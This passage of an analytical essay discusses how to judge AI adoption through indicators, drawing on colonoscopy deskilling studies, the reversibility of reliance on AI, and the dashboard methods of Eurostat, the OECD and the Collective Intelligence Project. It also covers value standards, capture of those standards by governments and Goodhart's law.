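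This result weakens the case that AI quickly deskills endoscopists, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%. AI had also made no significant difference to their results while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase nearly two years after they started, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill, although the researchers found no significant effect of time. Some of these doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

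A smaller study found better unaided performance after training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it, over each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training may have taught the doctors to look more carefully.

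This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look. The study did not randomly assign doctors to a kind of training, and detection rates vary widely between individual doctors, so one unusually good endoscopist among the three could account for much of the difference. The study does show that using AI doesn't inevitably worsen unaided performance. How people use it probably matters, as it did for the developers learning a new Python library.

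### Lost skill and lost benefit

When performance falls after AI is switched off, people may have lost an ability, or they may only have lost the help that AI was giving them. A measurement from before AI arrived separates the two:

fall on withdrawal = (with AI − before AI) + (before AI − without AI now)

The first bracket is the improvement over the old way of working. The second is the decline in unaided performance since then. The table applies this to the unadjusted results from Poland and Norway, in percentage points.

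| Group | Fall on withdrawal | Improvement over the old way | Decline in unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | 2.9 | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 3.2 | 7.6 | −4.4 |
| Norwegian, experienced | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

Performance fell by almost the same amount in the first two groups when AI was withdrawn. The Polish figures suggest a loss of unaided ability, while the less experienced Norwegians did better without AI at the end than at the beginning (a gain that disappears after allowing for differences between individual endoscopists). Comparing only performance with and without AI would miss this difference and make the groups look equally dependent. Detecting it requires a reliable comparison with past performance, which the change in Polish patients could have distorted. An organisation that doesn't measure performance before it adopts AI won't be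 able to make that comparison.

### Drills and outages

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with AI switched off. The Polish centres' system of switching AI on and off by date already resembles a permanent drill. It has the advantage that doctors can't easily choose to work unaided only on simple cases. In METR's second experiment, by contrast, developers could hold back tasks.

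A short drill may include too few cases to reveal a decline. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. A clinic that does 50 a week would need almost 14 weeks without AI to reach that number. Testing staff on old cases with known answers is faster and spares patients a possibly worse examination, but people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

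The concern about practice is older than AI. The Polish team's reply to the letters cites aviation research in which too much automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills. Regular manual practice could help, but it maintains only the first part of reversibility. An airline whose pilots all fly well by hand might still be unable to run its timetable if its scheduling software failed.

Testing the other parts takes a longer, less convenient drill. Hospital B could switch off its AI for a week without warning the department and record who made the decision, how long staff took to change over, how many scans went unread and what the week cost. It should also check that the fallback doesn't need the system it replaces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that recovery arrangements may depend on the same infrastructure as the service that failed. For example, a manual procedure is useless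 if the only copy of the instructions is on a server that is down.

A real outage is a harder test because it can't be scheduled for a quiet week, but its results can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Staff may cope with a six-hour failure by postponing work, which would not help them in the sixth week of an outage. They may also cope badly in the first hours and then recover quickly, as Hospital A would. Recovery from a local failure is also weak evidence about a national one, in which neighbouring hospitals couldn't take the patients.

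### Electricity and vaccines

Reliance that is hard to reverse isn't necessarily harmful. No modern hospital could go back to working without electricity, and hardly anyone thinks electrification was a mistake. Vaccination creates a kind of dependence too. When a country has vaccinated children against measles for decades, it has prevented so many infections that few people have immunity from the disease itself, so stopping would expose the country to large outbreaks.

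People reorganise their lives around technologies that work, which makes those technologies hard to give up. We should therefore expect reliance on AI to become less reversible in a good transition as well as in a bad one. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger of entanglement by comparing AI to power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs". The same comparison can equally support the view that entanglement with AI will be worth it.

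Hospitals prepare for power cuts by installing generators, rather than by planning to work without electricity. Similarly, the fallback for an AI system could be another AI system from a different supplier. This might be cheaper and safer than keeping a reserve of human experts, and it could satisfy someone who cares about welfare or resilience, provided the two systems don't fail for the same reasons. It would do less for someone who cares about human influence, since people would have no more say than before.

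AI also differs from electricity in ways that weaken the analogy. Unlike a power grid, AI can recommend whom to treat or refuse someone's claim for benefits. People who depend on electricity can still judge whether it is serving them well. Dependence on AI is more worrying because it could leave fewer people able to detect that something had gone wrong. If endoscopists came to see only what AI marked, they would be less able to notice what it missed. A hospital could still find out from later cancer diagnoses, but that might take years.

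### When low reversibility should change a reading

Low reversibility should make an observer more cautious about a reading under three conditions.

Irreversible reliance on AI is dangerous only when the stakes are high. Little harm would follow if office workers permanently forgot how to format footnotes without AI, but doctors who lost the skill of detecting cancer without it might miss cases when it failed or was unavailable.

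Keeping a change reversible is of much use only if we are also uncertain whether the change is good or bad. The evidence for electricity and measles vaccination is strong enough that we gain little from being able to give them up. For AI in colonoscopy, the Polish and Norwegian studies had different results on unaided skill, and according to the reply to the letters, many observational studies have found that using AI does not improve detection.

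Finally, people must still be able to learn something that would affect their decision, which is the condition for quasi-option value. Endoscopy meets this condition because researchers can run better trials while hospitals keep some examinations free of AI. If nothing could settle the question in time, a fallback might still be worth having in case of outages, but not to allow a later choice.

When all three conditions hold, low reversibility lowers the probability of harm at which an observer should warn, but it doesn't change her estimate of that probability. Suppose both hospitals have a 15% probability that their use of AI is going badly. Hospital A could return to its old level of service in the fourth week, so a missed danger would be three times as bad as a false alarm, and the medical director should act only above 25%. At Hospital B, the harm would continue for most of a year, so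 a missed danger would be nine times as bad, and the board should act above 10%. A 15% probability therefore justifies action at Hospital B but not yet at Hospital A. Hospital B could act without removing AI. It could start by having its radiologists read a random tenth of scans unaided, which would show how well they perform and give them practice.

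## Publishing a verdict on a dashboard

Anyone who puts an AI indicator on a public dashboard has to decide whether to mark a rise as good or bad, and by whose values. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives each indicator an arrow by a fixed rule. The OECD lets readers choose how much each part of life matters. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys people around the world about AI and asks for their own assessment.

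### Eurostat's arrows

Eurostat's *Sustainable development in the European Union* (2026) tracks the EU's progress towards the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted in 2015. Eurostat calculates how fast each indicator has moved, usually over about five years and again over about 15:

yearly growth rate = (latest value / first value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

Eurostat calls it significant progress when an indicator has moved in the desired direction by at least 1% a year. Slower movement counts as moderate progress, and anything within 0.1% of zero counts as no progress. The same limits apply to movement in the wrong direction. For example, the richest fifth of people in the EU had 4.99 times the income of the poorest fifth in the 2019 data and 4.66 times in the 2024 data. The ratio fell by 1.4% a year, so the indicator gets a green upward arrow, even though the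 number went down.

Where the EU has set a numerical target, Eurostat compares the actual growth rate with the rate needed to reach the target on time. Road deaths fell by 2.6% a year from 2019 to 2024, but halving them by 2030 required a fall of 6.1% a year. The actual rate was 43% of the required one, and Eurostat classes anything below 60% as insufficient progress. Without a target, Eurostat would have classed the same fall as significant progress.

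A fixed rule makes it hard for a publisher to adjust the verdict after seeing the data. Eurostat has used the 1% threshold for more than 15 years, partly because it is easy to explain. But the verdict can depend on how the publisher expresses the indicator, because Eurostat applies the same growth-rate formula to indicators that are already percentages. Suppose AI's share of decisions in a ministry rises from 1% to 2% in five years, and the ministry considers this undesirable. AI's share has grown by about 15% a year, which would count as a significant movement away from the goal, but the human share has fallen from 99% to 98%, or by 0.2% a year, which would count as only a moderate one.

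The rule also can't determine which direction is desirable. In both the EU and UN systems, people decide that before the calculation starts. Eurostat's *EU SDG Indicator set 2024* (2024) requires every indicator to allow "an unambiguous interpretation of the desired direction of change", as set out in EU policies. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment 2025* uses a similar growth formula, with separate criteria for indicators that should increase and those that should decrease.

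Asylum applications are an exception. Eurostat reports that the EU received 1,485 first-time applications per million inhabitants in 2025, and that applications fell 27% from the year before. But it gives them no arrow and marks the assessment as "not applicable", presumably because a fall could mean that fewer people need protection or that fewer can reach a place where they can ask for it.

An AI dashboard could likewise publish the share of official decisions made by AI with no arrow beside it. A horizontal arrow would mislead readers into thinking that nothing was changing.

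Leaving out an arrow can still affect the overall verdict. Eurostat averages the scores of only the indicators it can assess, and it reports significant progress towards "Reduced inequalities" without counting asylum applications. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, Eurostat assesses a goal if it can evaluate 75% of the goal's indicators. An AI dashboard with the same rule could report good progress overall while leaving out the most disputed indicators.

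Eurostat's arrows also don't show whether the current level is acceptable, what caused a change, or whether anyone could undo it. Eurostat acknowledges that some changes for the worse, such as biodiversity loss, might be irreversible, but it gives them the same kind of arrow as any other change for the worse.

### Letting readers set the weights

The OECD's *Better Life Index* compares countries on 11 dimensions of well-being. Readers rate each dimension from 0 ("not important") to 10 ("very important"), and every rating starts at 5. The index divides each rating by the sum of all 11 ratings to get that dimension's weight. If someone raises knowledge and skills to 10 and leaves the other ten at 5, that dimension gets 10/60, or about 17%, of the weight.

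The OECD puts its 24 indicators on a common scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) with the formula

(value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For something bad, such as homicide, the OECD subtracts the result from 1. Readers choose the weights, but the OECD decides whether each indicator counts as good or bad. Few people would object to its choice for homicide. If the index included the share of official decisions made by AI, however, readers could choose how much that mattered but not whether it was good. Setting the weight to 0 would only remove the indicator. An index of AI's effects could instead let readers rate such indicators from −10 to 10.

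Weights alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose an index scores two countries out of 100 on the quality of their public services and on human influence over decisions. (The scores are illustrative.)

| Country | Service quality | Human influence | Total if services get 70% and influence 30% | Total if services get 30% and influence 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 68 | 52 |
| B | 55 | 70 | 59.5 | 65.5 |

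Country A leads only if services get more than about 54.5% of the weight. Equal default weights would therefore not be neutral, because they would put B ahead by 62.5 to 60. Instead of naming a winner, the publisher could report the weight at which the lead changes, so that readers could see which country comes out ahead given their own values. This isn't necessary when one country leads whatever the weights, as a third country would if it scored 85 for services and 75 for influence.

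A weighted total also lets good services make up for any loss of influence. With 70% of the weight on services, a country that scored 98 for services and 0 for influence would get 68.6, slightly more than A. Someone who values influence in itself might prefer to set a minimum score for it. If the minimum were 50, A would fail however good its services were.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues argue for a combined index of who holds power over AI. They say measures such as the Human Development Index have influenced policy because they turn a complicated subject into a number people can easily compare. But they consider measuring power as a single number a common pitfall, so they propose an index with several dimensions. They also cite a handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which warns that a badly built or misused index can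 mislead. One of the handbook's ten recommended steps is to test how much the results depend on choices such as the weights.

The weights readers choose may depend on their circumstances. *What matters the most to people* analyses the weights chosen by close to 130,000 users of the Better Life Index, and tests whether people's satisfaction with a part of life affects the weight they give it. If people who had got used to having little influence gave influence less weight, a country's total score could rise even though neither its services nor its citizens' influence had improved.

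### Asking the public

CIP created the Global Pulse, a set of survey indicators that it updates every two months, to track how AI spreads, how much people trust it and what they think of its effects. Jackson accepts in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* that no single statistic can show whether AI is making things better or worse. CIP therefore asks people in the survey how they weigh the advantages and disadvantages.

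Some questions are about what people notice, such as whether AI is displacing workers in their community and whether their employer expects them to use it. Others ask whether technologies are worth their risks, from messaging apps to AI agents and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work). People also say whether they expect AI to improve or worsen things such as the cost of living and their free time over the next decade.

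In the first results, no technology got strong support from more than 25% of respondents. Chatbots had considerably more net support than agents or artificial general intelligence. Even people who thought they would probably lose their jobs expected most aspects of daily life to get noticeably better.

CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers many of the same topics and combines seven rounds of surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 53% of people expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23% expected AI to worsen it, while 28% thought AI would make good jobs more available and 55% thought it would make them less available. A dashboard would show optimism if it used the first question and alarm if it used the second. If the same people answered both, at least 8% of them expected both a better community and fewer good jobs.

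The index also reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. That figure could rise because chatbots have improved or because politicians have behaved badly. Jackson sees a danger in such trust because chatbots have no duty of care to their users and nobody can vote them out.

The sample is large enough for a rough picture of world opinion but not for comparing countries. CIP told a reader that one round surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, in a sample stratified to be representative. That is about 14 people per country. If half of 14 randomly chosen people approved of AI, the margin of error would be about 26 percentage points either way. Even the seven rounds together average fewer than 90 people per country.

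Asking the public gives more people a say in the verdict than having officials write a rule. But respondents don't state their value standards, so two people could both say chatbots are worth the risk, one because they save time and the other because they make it easier to challenge officials. Respondents also can't observe what would have happened without AI. In the 2025 index, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, while 4.8% felt less certain. If AI also influences what people believe about AI, their approval is weaker evidence that it does them good.

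### A statement to accompany the verdict

Eurostat, the OECD and CIP each supply part of what a reader needs to judge a verdict on AI. A publisher could provide the rest in a six-line statement. Five lines cover the steps from a reading to a verdict: what is counted, the baseline, the counterfactual (with the evidence for it), the value standard and reversibility. The other line describes a result that would have led to the opposite verdict, and the publisher should ideally write it before the data arrive.

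This format combines the arguments about indicators, evidence and values. It is not an established standard, and it is unclear whether it would help readers make better judgments.

Suppose AI's share of decisions on benefit claims in a country rises from 20% to 60% in two years. Some offices adopt AI and others are still waiting for it, which gives the publisher a comparison group. The table completes the statement for a reader who puts welfare first and for one who puts human influence first. (All the figures are illustrative.)

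| | Welfare first | Influence first |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | Going well so far | Going badly |
| **What is counted** | Claims that software grants or refuses before an official sees them | The same, but this leaves out claims where an official approves the software's advice without reading the file |
| **Baseline** | 20% two years ago | The same |
| **Counterfactual** | Wrong decisions fell from 8% to 5% in offices with AI and from 8% to 7% in the others, so AI's estimated effect is −2 points | The share of wrongly refused claimants who win on appeal fell from 25% to 10% in offices with AI and stayed at 25% in the others, so AI's estimated effect is −15 points |
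| **Value standard** | Claimants get the right money quickly, whoever decides | Claimants can effectively challenge decisions about their lives |
| **What would have counted the other way** | Errors falling no faster than in the other offices, or more people wrongly left with no income | Appeals working at least as well as before |
| **Reversibility** | Staff handled 40% of claims in a drill without AI, and full recovery would take nine months, so a failure would leave many people unpaid | The same drill suggests that the agency could not easily refuse its supplier's terms |

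These readers agree on the figures but judge the same rise by different outcomes, and each can see what would change the other's verdict. Both would also have to reconsider if the waiting offices turned out to be a poor comparison, perhaps because they handle harder claims.

The publisher would still have to choose which standards to include. Welfare, human influence, fair distribution and resilience were useful for judging the benefits agency, and claimants could help define them, as people in financial hardship did for the charity Turn2us. If the verdict is a warning, the publisher should also give the probability of danger and how much harm it assumed a false alarm and a missed danger would each cause.

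### Should publishers give a verdict at all?

Many statisticians would say their job is to report the data and leave the judgment to readers. One reply is that publishers already make judgments when they decide what to measure, where a chart starts and what to write above it. A chart of AI-decided claims without figures on appeals would favour the reader who puts welfare first, even if it had no arrows.

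This reply shows that a dashboard can't be completely neutral, but not that every publisher should add a verdict. A national statistical office needs the trust of people with opposing politics, and it could lose that trust by announcing that a government's use of AI is going badly. It would probably do better to publish the definition, baseline, causal estimate and reversibility test, and let others complete the remaining lines. The case for a full statement is much stronger for a campaign group, company or research institute that will announce a verdict anyway.

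### Could a government capture the values?

A government that could write the value standard might choose one by which its own policies succeed. Policy and measurement are already close at Eurostat, which is part of the European Commission and takes the desired directions for its indicators from EU policy. When Eurostat reviewed its indicators for 2024, it received comments from 11 Commission services and 16 member states. It planned to replace an indicator of public confidence in EU institutions with one on victims of human trafficking, to match an EU directive. The planned change shows that policy priorities can determine what a dashboard measures, though it isn't evidence of manipulation, and there are good reasons to count victims of trafficking.

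Capture can happen whether or not the values are stated, but it is harder to notice when they aren't. Stating them lets critics object to a particular choice, and publishing verdicts under two or more standards makes it harder to present one as the only possible result. Fixing the rule in advance also helps, because a government would have to change it publicly. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers, companies, policymakers and civil society settle the content of their index through the Delphi method. In this method, experts give anonymous opinions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

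These safeguards don't work if the government controls the whole process. It could choose two standards that both favour it, or invite only friendly experts. Critics then need enough data to publish a rival verdict. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* links to an open dataset that anyone can reanalyse, but a benefits agency can't publish its claimants' files so freely. If the government allowed it, an independent auditor with access to the files would be a partial substitute.

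### What happens when the indicator becomes a target?

Publishing a verdict gives people a reason to improve the number instead of what it measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Campbell's law*, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the same decade, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors.

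Suppose ministers start judging managers at the benefits agency by how many planted errors their reviewers catch. The managers could plant easier errors, and the score would rise while reviewers missed as many real errors as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Reviewers might also protect their score by holding up every claim that looked slightly unusual, so claimants would wait longer for their money. Campbell's law also covers this kind of harm.

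The agency could reduce both problems by having outsiders plant the errors and change them regularly. It could also publish waiting times and later corrections beside the score, since several measures are harder to manipulate when improving one tends to worsen another. And it could avoid tying managers' pay to any of these measures.

But public criticism can put managers under pressure even if no bonus depends on the result. The six-line statement could also make manipulation easier, because managers can see from it which result would reverse the verdict. The publisher could keep the test's details secret until afterwards, but outsiders would then be less likely to notice a badly designed test before it affected anyone. It may be impossible to make a measure both completely open and hard to game.

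### Would a full statement delay warnings?

Estimating what AI caused could take years, and the people at risk may need a warning this week. The statement shouldn't prevent a prompt warning, because a publisher can write "unknown" on any line. If reviewers who caught 80% of planted errors last month catch only 50% this month, the agency could warn its managers the same day. The agency would report what it counted, compare the result with last month's, and say that nobody yet knows whether AI is the cause. Managers could then have a second person check the riskiest decisions while they investigate.

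Officials who don't want to act can use each "unknown" as a reason to wait, and a supplier's confident claim that everything is fine may look more convincing than an honest warning with three unknowns. The agency should therefore ask for the same six lines from anyone who says that things are going well, and decide beforehand which precautions don't need a complete statement. Even so, someone has to be willing to act before the counterfactual is known. If the agency dismisses its last experienced caseworkers while it waits for that estimate, there may be nobody left to take over from the AI when the estimate arrives.
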